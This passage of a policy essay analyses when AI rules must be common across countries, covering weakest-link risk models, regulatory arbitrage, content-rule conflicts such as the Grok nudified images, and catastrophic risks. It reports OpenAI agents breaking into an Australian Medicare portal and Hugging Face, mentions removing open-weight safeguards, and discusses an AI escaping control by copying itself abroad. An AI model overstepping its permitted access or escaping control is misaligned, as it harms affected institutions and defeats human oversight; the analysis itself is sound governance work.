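- Weakest link: X is the smallest single contribution, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.
- Best shot: X is the largest single contribution, and the others add nothing.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied the same classification to goods that benefit the whole world. A review by Anomaly (2009) gives the book's main examples. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined effort, and small emitters such as Monaco hardly affect the result. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the disease can spread again from any country that still has it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country could build a system that protects everyone.

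Hirshleifer argued that the weakest-link case produces the best results, because participants who cut their contribution below everyone else's immediately get less of the good themselves and can't rely on others to make up the difference. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As predicted, participants relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

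This is encouraging only if the participants want similar amounts of the good and are able to contribute. A government in the middle of a civil war may want to eradicate polio but be unable to vaccinate children. According to Anomaly, Barrett argues that weakest-link problems give every country a reason to support the development and stability of the others.

The way efforts combine doesn't determine whether countries will cooperate. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change both depend on a sum of efforts, yet the Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did not. Barrett attributes the difference to the treaties' incentives. Montreal included the threat of trade sanctions against countries that stayed out or failed to comply, while Kyoto's limits applied to only 38 wealthy countries. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete. Companies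 had cheap substitutes for the chemicals that damage ozone, but there was no equally cheap substitute for fossil fuels.

### Ten countries and ten laboratories

An invented example shows how much one lax country can matter. Ten countries each host one AI laboratory. Nine have rules strict enough to keep their laboratory's chance of causing a global disaster at 0.1 per cent a year. The tenth has lax rules, and its laboratory's chance is 2 per cent a year.

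The world gets through the year safely only if all ten laboratories do. The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − 0.999^9 × 0.98, or about 2.9 per cent. Over ten years at this rate it would be about 25 per cent.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Nine laboratories at 0.1%, one at 2% | 2.9% |
| The nine careful countries halve their risk | 2.4% |
| The nine careful countries close their laboratories | 2.0% |
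| The lax country brings its risk down to 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Three laboratories move to the lax country | 8.3% |

If the nine careful countries gave up advanced AI altogether, they would still face more than two-thirds of the original risk. Persuading the tenth country to adopt their rules would work better, because it would cut the total risk by about two-thirds without closing any laboratories.

The total risk is close to the sum of the ten countries' risks, one of which is much larger than the rest. Greater care in the other nine countries still lowers the total by almost half a percentage point. In a pure weakest-link problem it would change nothing, because safety would depend only on the tenth country. With 20 careful laboratories instead of nine, the careful ones together would contribute about as much risk as the lax one, and tightening their rules further would matter more.

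The example is closer to a weakest link if we consider effort instead of risk. If halving a laboratory's risk costs the same everywhere, money spent in the lax country removes 20 times as much risk as the same amount spent in a careful one. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls intermediate cases of this general kind "weaker-link", and Hirshleifer's weakest link is the extreme case.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

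- A disaster harms all ten countries equally, wherever it starts.
- The laboratories' risks are independent. This matters little here. If the same underlying cause were behind every disaster, the total could fall to 2 per cent, but no lower.
- A laboratory that moves takes on the risk level of its new country. A careful company might keep its habits, in which case 8.3 per cent is too high.
- Somebody knows the probabilities. Nobody has measured such figures for real laboratories.

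The example also leaves out the benefits of AI, which may be why the tenth country has lax rules. Suppose a disaster would cost each country $1 trillion. Reducing the lax laboratory's risk to 0.1 per cent would be worth about $19 billion a year to its own country and $190 billion to all ten. If the precautions cost $50 billion a year, the lax country would be better off without them, even though the ten countries together would gain about $140 billion a year from them. This cross-border externality would exist even if no one were reckless or badly informed.

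The other nine countries could also pay the tenth to take the precautions. Their share of the gain is about $171 billion, far more than the $31 billion the tenth would lose. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which voluntary transfers between governments solve spillover problems without a central authority, but they treat these as exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency. The nine would also need a way to check that the tenth had taken the precautions.

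### Would companies move to the laxest country?

The last line of the table, in which three laboratories move, is an example of regulatory arbitrage. If governments weaken their rules to keep or attract companies, they may start a race to the bottom. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions, but he gives no data on how often this happens.

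Lancieri and colleagues explain why digital companies can move activities abroad fairly cheaply to avoid a country's rules. A carmaker that leaves a country must still bring its cars through customs to sell them there, while an online service can reach the same customers from abroad. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence. European users could still reach the service, but EU copyright law did not cover the scanning. AI developers may have a similar incentive to train models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training abroad.

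Governments sometimes profit from such moves. Lancieri and colleagues say that Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, which gave it a reason to keep both, and that Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. They also see early signs of a race to the bottom in campaigns against privacy and safety rules for AI.

Even so, they consider evasion of this kind relatively rare, partly because governments can extend their laws to cover what companies do abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data held by American companies anywhere in the world. Companies can also withdraw a product. Apple and Meta have withheld AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. That deprives Europeans of the models, but it doesn't move dangerous activity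 to a laxer country.

California is a useful case because so many AI companies are based there. Lancieri and colleagues report that technology companies cited an innovation race when they pressed the governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. A year later California passed a frontier AI law anyway, and New York followed. The threat of losing companies didn't prevent regulation, although it may have made the eventual law milder.

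Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Oates finds the usual argument puzzling, because a government that cares about its residents should also care about the pollution they breathe. With Robert Schwab, he built a model in which local governments compete for business and still choose efficient environmental standards. The model assumes that each government is too small to affect the national capital market, does not act strategically towards its neighbours, and has the right taxes available. If a government can tax only mobile capital, for example, it has a reason to set lax standards to keep it from leaving.

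The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguishes races to laxity from races to undesirable results. The distinction matters because loosening a country's rules might improve them if they are stricter than its people want. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* rejects the race to the bottom as a general argument for federal minimum standards, but accepts harm that crosses state borders as a reason for them.

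The case for a common AI rule, too, should probably rest mainly on cross-border harm, which exists even if no company ever moves. Where there is such harm, competition for companies makes it worse. In the ten-country example, a country that attracts a laboratory gets all the jobs and tax revenue but bears only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, so Oates and Schwab's reassuring model doesn't apply.

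Arbitrage can also matter even when it is unlikely. Suppose the nine careful countries pass stricter laws that halve their laboratories' risk, but three of those laboratories may move to the lax country as a result. The total risk is 2.4 per cent if they stay and about 8.0 per cent if they leave. The stricter laws make the world less safe on average if the chance of departure is above roughly 8 per cent.

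Real frontier developers would probably find such a move difficult. They depend on large data centres, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that large physical assets make evasion more expensive. However, a developer could keep its headquarters in place and rent computing power abroad for the riskiest work.

### When strict markets export their rules

Competition can also push standards upwards. The Brussels effect occurs when companies adopt a large market's strict rule worldwide, although the law requires it only in that market. In a recent example, after the EU required a common charging port, USB-C, Apple put it in iPhones everywhere, though it could have kept its own connector for other markets. An older name, the California effect, comes from the state's strict limits on car exhaust, which other states later adopted.

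According to Lancieri and colleagues, the Brussels effect requires a large market with the capacity to regulate, and a product that companies can't easily withdraw from that market or split into versions. Other governments also have to accept the result. Governments didn't feel strongly about Apple's old connector, but Lancieri and colleagues expect them to feel much more strongly about AI, which they increasingly treat as a matter of national security. The researchers therefore predict fragmented rules with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than a Brussels effect or worldwide harmonisation. This forecast comes from a simple model of how governments and companies behave, and it may be too broad, because some AI rules are easier to export than others.

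The most important difference between rules is probably how easily a company can comply by making a separate version of its product for one country. A developer can cheaply give German users a different warning or filter, but training a second model for Germany would cost more. If a large market requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and a test leads the developer to fix the model, customers everywhere get the safer version.

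But the Brussels effect, like any condition on market entry, affects only developers that want to sell in the strict market. The lax laboratory in the ten-country example might serve only its own government. Strict markets can therefore improve the behaviour of companies that already have a commercial reason to be careful without reducing the largest source of risk.

### The test

Four questions can help to decide whether a particular rule needs to be common.

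1. If one country keeps a weak rule, will people elsewhere suffer serious harm that their own laws can't prevent? If not, countries can safely differ. They may still want a shared format or mutual recognition to save companies money.
2. How much of the total harm would come from the laxest country, and could the activity move there? If the answer to either part is "a lot" or "easily", an agreement among careful countries will leave out the place that matters most.
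3. Would something short of a common rule make that country more careful? It might need money or expertise, respond to payment, or depend on sales to a stricter market.
4. What would a wrong common rule cost? If countries disagree about the aim, or the evidence is likely to change, they should agree on a narrow minimum that they can revise.

Only the first question is needed for rules on bias in hiring tools and for most rules on content. A rule on models that could cause mass deaths also requires the second question, which is the most important one in that case.

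New York and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and the difference does little harm to anyone abroad. But people abroad could be seriously harmed if neither state passed on a warning to a country where the same model was running. Countries therefore have more reason to agree on sharing urgent reports than on the deadline for filing them.

Online fraud committed with AI tools is harder to classify. It routinely crosses borders, and the victim's government often can't reach the offender, so separate rules are not enough. But the fraud comes from many countries, none of which accounts for most of it, and courts or banks can sometimes return the money. If most countries met a common minimum, the world would get most of the benefit and could tolerate a few refusals.

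## Why can countries keep different rules on AI content?

Content moderation means the rules and practices governing what a service or model may show, generate or spread. Denying the Holocaust in public is a crime in Germany, so a company offering a chatbot there has good reason to block requests for a leaflet that denies the Holocaust. Americans can legally ask the same chatbot for that leaflet. The two countries can keep different rules because Americans lose nothing from the German rule, and Germans lose little from the American one as long as the leaflet stays out of Germany.

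Most content rules work this way, so they don't have to be common under the test's first question, which is about serious harm abroad. The main exceptions are rules on content that harms someone other than its viewers, such as a fake nude image of a real woman, and rules on content aimed at a country's voters from abroad.

### What four jurisdictions require

| Jurisdiction | Content that services must block or remove | Labels on AI-generated content |
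|---|---|---|
| China | Anything that incites subversion of state power, harms national unity or is obscene, among other categories | Visible labels and hidden marks in the file |
| EU | Whatever is illegal under EU law or a member state's law | Machine-readable marks, plus a notice on deepfakes |
| United States | A few categories, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent | No general federal duty |
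| United Kingdom | Illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent; services must also shield children from some legal content | No general duty |

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In an article for the economics site ProMarket, Fritz and Giardini compared how China and the EU try to make AI fair. Both require non-discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight.

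The EU's main law on online content is the Digital Services Act (DSA). It mostly leaves other laws to define what content is illegal, so the definition can differ between member states. It also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked.

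In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most speech for the opinion it expresses, even if that opinion is hateful. Congress can still act against narrower harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, after a valid request from the person shown.

European human rights law protects free expression but lets governments restrict speech where necessary to protect other people's rights or public safety. The Chinese government treats control of political information as part of national security. Better evidence wouldn't end these disagreements. Even if researchers found out how many people a racist video persuades, countries would still have to decide how much free speech to give up to reduce that number.

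### How can one model follow several sets of rules?

A company doesn't have to train a separate model for each country. It can train one and change the service around it.

1. The service estimates the user's country from an internet address, account details or a payment card.
2. It gives the model instructions for that country, such as subjects to decline.
3. A second program, called a classifier, checks the request and the answer, and blocks what breaks the local rules.
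4. The service adds any label that the country requires.
5. If the user posts the result on a social network, the network can hide it in some countries and leave it up in others.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, described this approach in January 2026 when he said that Grok's operating principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026).

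The company has to pay for legal advice, classifiers that work in each language, and people to handle complaints. Some companies decide a market isn't worth the expense. Fritz and Giardini note that OpenAI left China in 2024 and Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store, though content rules may not have been the only reason. One model can still serve the EU, American and Chinese markets with different settings, although IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) reports a claim that the three regimes make a single compliance programme "no longer feasible". That may be true of paperwork such as registration in China.

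Users can also get around filters that apply only in their country. They can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, or copy a file and send it privately. If the developer has published the model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters.

A strict country's content rules can affect users abroad through its AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and users elsewhere found that it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The American company Perplexity then retrained the model to answer them. Anyone who disliked the Chinese restrictions could also use a different model, so the harm was limited.

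How much a leak matters depends on whom the content hurts. Suppose a country blocks a racist video for its 10 million internet users, and 3 per cent get around the block. The other 9.7 million still don't see it, so the rule mostly achieves its purpose. If the video is instead an AI-generated nude video of a real woman, the 300,000 people who get around the block may include her employer. People abroad can also still see the video if only her own country blocks it.

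### Can one country's court remove content everywhere?

The EU's highest court faced this problem in two 2019 cases that did not involve AI. The first concerned the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google to drop such links worldwide. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) explains that Google removed them only from the European versions of its search engine and from searches made in France on any version. CNIL fined the company €100,000, and Google appealed.

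In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU decided that EU law did not require Google to remove search links worldwide, partly because numerous countries outside the EU don't recognise a right to have such links removed or approach it differently. Google still had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for every member state and discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions, according to the press release *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019).

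However, the ruling left room for worldwide orders. The judges said that the EU's legislators could require them. IPPT's summary of the judgment, *Google v CNIL* (2019), emphasises that national authorities could also still issue them where appropriate.

Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that insulted her. The judges held that EU law doesn't stop a national court from ordering a host to remove an illegal comment, identical copies and, in some circumstances, equivalent ones. European Sources Online's *Case C-18/18* reports that such an order may apply worldwide, within the limits of international law. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 warned that national courts could now force companies to remove posts by users in other countries.

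Both rulings permit worldwide removal without requiring it, so countries can keep separate content rules only if their courts show restraint in ordering it. Suppose ten countries each forbid a different 2 per cent of all posts. Users in each country lose 2 per cent if every order applies only at home, but 20 per cent if every order applies worldwide, and most of that 20 per cent is legal where they live.

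A worldwide order is easier to defend when nearly every country already forbids the content, because then it overrides few people's laws.

### What did the Grok images show?

According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025, and users of his social network X began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks. Over 23,000 appeared to depict children, according to Jahangir's *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (2026).

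By early February, authorities in at least 11 jurisdictions had responded, each under its own law. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Philippines followed, as Digital Watch reports. The European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations into X's handling of illegal content, and Canada's privacy commissioner looked into whether the people in the images had consented. California's justice department was investigating too, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026). India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing, and Italy's data protection authority warned that such images could be criminal, as ThePrint reports. Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images, and Australia's online safety regulator asked X about its safeguards.

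On 14 January, X announced new limits. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, X blocked edited images of real people in revealing clothing everywhere, but blocked newly generated ones only where they are illegal. But Digital Watch describes both limits as applying only where the images are illegal. Taylor Wessing cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning, and that the changes did not cover the Grok Assistant on X.

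The episode gives some support to separate rules. Governments acted within days without a treaty, and a block gave even a medium-sized market some influence. Malaysia restored access after X added safety measures. But Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the tool kept running in the United States with limited government intervention. Malaysia's block did little to protect a woman in Kuala Lumpur if a user in Texas could still alter her photograph to make her appear undressed and post it.

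Her case satisfies the first question of the test, so there is a good argument for a common minimum on intimate images made without consent. Such a minimum wouldn't stop people who download image generators and run them privately, but it could stop most of the abuse if most comes from large, convenient services. The Grok images became so numerous partly because the tool was built into a social network, where users needed only a photograph and a short request.

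### Would a common rule on child abuse images be enough?

Countries already come close to a common rule on child sexual abuse material. More than 170 have joined a United Nations protocol from 2000 that requires them to criminalise it. They still differ on images that involve no real child. The US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on such images in 2002, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one. There is much less room for disagreement about images made from photographs of real children.

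Yet the near-universal ban didn't prevent the Grok images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026 and had not concluded it by early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools or better enforcement of its existing rules.

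A shared ban also doesn't settle who is responsible for violations. In July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child abuse images. xAI was itself facing lawsuits alleging that the company was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

Governments would probably gain more from enforcing their laws on this material together than from making the wording of those laws more alike. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network brings together regulators from several countries, but it can't enforce anything, and national laws limit the information its members may share. According to Jahangir, South Korea's regulator has suggested that the network could lead joint investigations. With that power, its members could have asked X for one set of evidence about Grok instead of sending separate requests.

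### Labels that software abroad can read

Labels raise a different problem because software can't always read them. A watermark is a pattern that an AI system hides in the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text. Software can usually detect it only by knowing the method, and sometimes also needs a secret key. A label can also be stored in an image file's metadata, the information saved with the picture, but a screenshot doesn't copy the metadata.

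The EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, IBTimes UK reports. China requires both visible labels and metadata marks. If a Chinese app produces a fake video that follows China's rules and someone posts it on a Spanish website, viewers may not be able to read the Chinese caption, and the website's software may not look for the mark that Chinese law prescribes. Few people in Spain would then know that the video is fake, even though the app obeyed Chinese law.

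Fritz and Giardini add that people get used to the labels their own government requires, and may wrongly trust content from places where the rules cover different cases. A shared technical format would help with the Spanish website. It should show that a file is AI-generated without revealing who made it, since a government could use that information to find its critics. Even with a shared format, viewers couldn't assume that an unmarked video is real, because some people will use models that add no mark or will remove the mark.

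Detectors that anyone can use also help forgers, who can keep altering a video until the detector no longer finds a watermark. Companies may therefore want to share their detectors only with platforms and public authorities, which would leave out small websites and many users.

### Foreign interference in elections

Suppose a group in country A makes a false video of a candidate in country B and posts it while posing as voters in B. This is a cross-border externality, because A's weak rule can damage an election in which its own people don't vote. B can order platforms in its market to remove the video, but it can't easily punish the group, and the order may come after election day.

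A shared ban on false political content would be a poor solution. American law protects much false political speech, and any authority with the power to judge campaign claims could use that power against the opposition. Governments might more easily agree not to run covert campaigns in each other's elections and to share information about fake accounts. Such an agreement would apply to campaigns based on who is behind them and whether they hide their role, so governments wouldn't have to settle which opinions are acceptable.

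Even this would be difficult, because governments and legislators disagree about what counts as interference. In February 2026 the US House Judiciary Committee accused the European Commission of interfering in elections. Its report named national elections in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia, as well as the 2024 European elections, according to Radio Radio's *A Strasburgo parte l'indagine sulle ingerenze dell'UE* (2026). The Commission called the accusations absurd and completely unfounded.

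### The dispute over the Digital Services Act

Countries can come into serious conflict over content rules even when those rules could safely differ. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. It fined X for misleading verification badges, poor transparency about advertising and restricting researchers' access to data, not for leaving any particular post online.

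Later that month Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, accused five people of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American viewpoints. The United States imposed visa bans on people including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the two founders of HateAid, a German organisation that reports illegal content to platforms. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action*, describes the bans and the hearing that followed.

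The most relevant American complaint is that European rules also affect speech outside Europe. Infostart's *Amerikai vizsgálat* (2026) reports the House committee's claim that the Commission pressed platforms into rewriting their moderation rules worldwide, which limited what Americans could say. The committee relied on internal company documents it had subpoenaed. Records of meetings and pressure don't fully establish why a company changed its rules, since advertisers and users also make demands. But a platform can save money by applying one policy everywhere, so the effect is plausible. If the claim is true, the EU could help Americans without changing European law by asking platforms to apply its rules only to European users.

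The dispute is also about money. David Sacks, then a White House official, compared the EU's rules to a "digital speed trap" for fining American companies (The Indian Express, *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech*, 2026). In July 2026 a group of US lawmakers asked President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission has consistently rejected the charge that these laws single out American firms (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

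Days later Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a provision of US trade law that can lead to tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Ingham's *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (2026) explains that he was responding to a fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. The government had apparently not formally opened the investigation by 28 November, when Townhall was still urging it to do so in *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026).

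The visa bans are therefore good evidence that differences over content can damage diplomatic relations. The tariff threat is weaker evidence because it followed a competition case. The two governments have also handled part of the dispute through legal channels. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has said it will join X's court challenge to the €120 million fine.

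Common rules would hardly end this conflict, since the United States and the EU would first have to agree on the limits of free speech. They could more easily agree to enforce content rules only at home. The United States may be moving away from such an agreement. Jahangir cites a Reuters report that it planned an online portal to help Europeans and others see material their governments restrict, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. A government that helps people get around another country's restrictions makes it harder for the two countries to keep different rules.

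### Would a global content rule protect people better?

Supporters of common rules argue that human rights shouldn't depend on where a company or its users are. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) treats Grok's nudified images as a reason for international AI regulation. Musk called efforts to stop such images an "excuse for censorship". The supporters have the better case here, because such an image harms an identifiable person who didn't consent, and banning it leaves everyone free to express any opinion.

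Their argument is weaker for political speech. People in China lose a great deal when their government prevents them from reading about its abuses, and China's rules aren't good just because other countries can live with them. But a worldwide content rule would need the Chinese government's agreement to apply in China. That government would be unlikely to accept a rule that protected its critics, and it might ask for a ban on content that threatens "stability". Democracies would then have to either refuse or accept restrictions their voters had never chosen.

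Even a narrow agreement can carry this risk. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime that covers child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Human rights organisations opposed it, partly because it also helps governments get electronic evidence from each other for a much wider range of crimes, which in some countries include criticising the state. A safer minimum would define the forbidden images by what they show and whether the person consented, and would limit cross-border help to those offences.

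## Do catastrophic risks need common rules?

A government can block a foreign video that breaks its laws, but it can't keep out a contagious disease in the same way. Many people who accept that countries will differ on speech therefore want common rules on catastrophic risk. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A disaster that starts in one country can do serious harm in others.
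2. The other countries can't protect themselves with their own rules.
3. The country with the laxest rules contributes most of the risk.
4. The loss may be irreversible, so countries can't learn by trial and error which rules work.
5. Countries therefore need a common minimum.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists three reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic regulation. No jurisdiction can contain harm from AI within its borders, and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Checking compliance will also probably require cooperation, because the AI hardware supply chain is global.

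The conclusion follows only if a common minimum would make the laxest country more careful. It won't if that country stays out or doesn't enforce it.

The premises also need checking against specific dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. Manipulation raises much the same problems as foreign interference in elections. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control differ in who has to act and how far a country can defend itself.

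### Harm that crossed a border in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

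OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency didn't notice the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

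Australia was in the same position as country C in the hospital example. It could have protected the portal better, but it had no say in whether OpenAI ran the agent, what safeguards the company used or how closely staff watched it. An American rule could have covered all three decisions.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) calls it the most severe incident of this kind that OpenAI had identified. Hugging Face is based in New York, so the incident is better evidence that harm can spread beyond a developer's tests than that it can cross a border.

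Neither incident was a catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, the Medicare breach was far less harmful than an ordinary data breach in 2022 that exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million customers of Medibank, an Australian insurer. The Medicare breach shows that an AI system can interfere with a government that never approved it, even if the system's developer means no harm, but it gives little idea of how likely a much larger harm is.

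### Biological weapons

A biological weapon that spreads from person to person would cross borders easily, but an anthrax attack would mostly harm people near the place of release because anthrax doesn't spread that way.

Countries can protect themselves to some extent. Australia and New Zealand kept deaths from Covid-19 low in 2020 and 2021 by closing their borders, but the closures caused great hardship, and few countries are as easy to isolate. Governments can also fund vaccines, watch for outbreaks, and regulate laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order. But strict AI rules at home don't stop an attacker abroad from getting help from a foreign model.

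The laxest country matters a great deal because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose ten models could help a terrorist and nine of them have effective safeguards. The terrorist will use the tenth. The help available is

H = max(c1, c2, ..., cn),

where c1 to cn are the abilities of the models without effective safeguards. Better safeguards on the other nine models don't reduce H at all, so this is a weakest-link problem. In the ten-country example, by contrast, any laboratory could cause an accident, so greater care anywhere helped.

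Some evidence suggests that safeguards differ between countries. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight model from a Chinese company. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon. The difference in refusals may also matter less than the open weights, since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

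Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, may be dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so an AI rule would not be enough unless the countries that control access to these also acted.

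Nobody could undo the deaths from an outbreak or recall the virus. No responsible government would allow an outbreak in order to test its rules, even though countries can learn from one, as many did from Covid-19.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks crossed borders long before AI could help with them. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and infected computers in about 150 countries. But Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and organisations that had installed it were protected regardless of the law in the attackers' country.

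The premise that countries can't protect themselves is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks. Governments can require hospitals to install updates and keep backups, and defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers move faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

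Papadatos's point about speed has some support. In October 2026, GLM-5.2's successor turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. This finding comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. If attackers can do this routinely, the defence that worked against WannaCry may come too late.

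It is less clear that the laxest country contributes most of the risk. Attackers work from many countries, and some work for governments. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. A rule for AI companies could deny those groups some tools, but it wouldn't bind a state that builds its own.

Most losses from cyberattacks are recoverable. Companies can restore files from backups, and governments can tighten their rules after an attack. The exceptions are attacks that kill people, for example by causing a long power cut in winter, and attacks on systems that control nuclear weapons. The argument for common rules on cyberattacks is mainly about these exceptions.

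### Loss of control

The Medicare agent did something its developer, OpenAI, hadn't intended, but nothing suggests that the company lost the ability to switch it off. In a loss of control scenario, nobody could switch the system off. If it had copied itself to computers in many countries, it would be a problem for every country, and a country could do little with its own rules except protect its own computers. Even that might not help if the system were capable enough to threaten humanity's survival.

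The people who could prevent this are mostly the developer's staff and the government with authority over them. They would have to act early, perhaps before anyone abroad knew the system existed. Few companies can train the most capable systems, so an effective agreement might need few members. As in the ten-country example, the laxest country would account for most of the total risk if its laboratories were much less careful than the rest.

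Of the three dangers, loss of control best fits the irreversibility premise because the catastrophe could be existential, but it also has the weakest evidence. GCSP calls loss of control the most debated of the four concerns and the hardest to define.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the harm cross borders? | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Yes | Yes, if the system escapes |
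| How much do national defences help? | Somewhat | A good deal | Little |
| Would the laxest country contribute most of the risk? | Yes, if attackers can use its models | Less clear | Yes, if its laboratories are much less careful |
| Is the loss irreversible? | The deaths are | Usually not | Possibly for everyone |
| Who has to act? | AI developers, suppliers of biological materials, health authorities | AI developers, software makers, network operators | AI developers and the governments that oversee them |

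### Why rare disasters teach governments little

Trial and error would work badly even for disasters that every country could recover from. Suppose a strict rule leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year and a lax rule leaves 1 per cent. A country with the lax rule would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster. It would probably look as safe as the strict country, and its companies would have spent less on precautions.

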